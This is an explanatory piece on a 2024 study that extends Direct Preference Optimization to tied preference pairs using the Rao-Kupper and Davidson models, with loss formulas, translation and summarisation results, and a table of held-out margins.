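DPO cannot record that two responses are equally good. It treats one as the winner and trains the model to favour it, even if the choice was arbitrary. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the Bradley-Terry model with two older models that include a tie as a third outcome.

The Rao-Kupper model, from 1967, assumes that judges declare a tie when the difference they perceive is below some threshold $\alpha$. The Davidson model, from 1970, makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. Chen and colleagues set both so that equally good responses tie half the time. The probabilities are then

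$$P_{\text{RK}}(\text{win})=\sigma(m-\alpha),\qquad P_{\text{RK}}(\text{tie})=8\,\sigma(m-\alpha)\,\sigma(-m-\alpha),\qquad \alpha=\log 3,$$

$$P_{\text{D}}(\text{win})=\sigma(m/2)^2,\qquad P_{\text{D}}(\text{tie})=2\,\sigma(m/2)\,\sigma(-m/2).$$

In both models, the loss on a tied pair is lowest at a margin of zero. A tied pair therefore exerts no push at the start of DPO training, instead of a push of 0.5 in an arbitrary direction. If the margin later drifts from zero, the loss pulls it back, more strongly in the Rao-Kupper model, where the curvature at zero is three times as high as in the Davidson model.

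Chen and colleagues tested this on translation and summarisation. They had a 7-billion-parameter model write 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic quality measure. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For summarisation, they trained a model with DPO and counted the pair with the smallest margin for each prompt as tied.

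Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO made the models worse on all three test sets, but kept them closer to the reference model in Kullback-Leibler divergence. The smaller divergence is expected, because DPO's average loss is lowest at $p=q$, which for an evenly split pair means keeping the reference model's relative odds. In one translation run, the margins on tied pairs hardly changed, while those on clear pairs grew much less than without the ties.

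When Chen and colleagues trained on the same data with either tie model, quality no longer dropped. Both models performed about as well as DPO trained on clear pairs alone, and they stayed closer to the reference model. The main comparison doesn't include the tie models trained on clear pairs alone, so part of the benefit could come from how they change the loss on those pairs.

This is some of the best evidence for separating the effect of curvature from that of arbitrary labels. The tie models keep the close pairs in training and hold them at the boundary, which removes both the arbitrary push and the harm. If curvature caused the harm, the Rao-Kupper model, with a curvature of 0.375 on tied pairs, should have done worse than DPO on the same data, where the curvature is at most 0.25. It did better than DPO, and about as well as the Davidson model, where the curvature is 0.125.

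Discarding ties also has a cost that the quality scores don't reveal. The next table gives the average margins on translation pairs kept out of training, plus or minus one standard deviation, at $\beta=0.1$:

| Training | Clear pairs | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
| Rao-Kupper, clear and tied pairs | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 |
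| Davidson, clear and tied pairs | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 |

A DPO model trained without ties gave most tied pairs a preference probability close to 0 or 1. The average margin was near zero only because strong preferences in opposite directions cancelled out. Such a model would judge close comparisons poorly, even though its translations were as good as those of the tie models.

The ties in these experiments came from an automatic measure or a trained model, and people may be divided over pairs other than these. In 2024, Chen and colleagues knew of no large preference dataset with ties marked by annotators. MultiPref would allow a test with human judgements, because its annotators could call a pair a tie.
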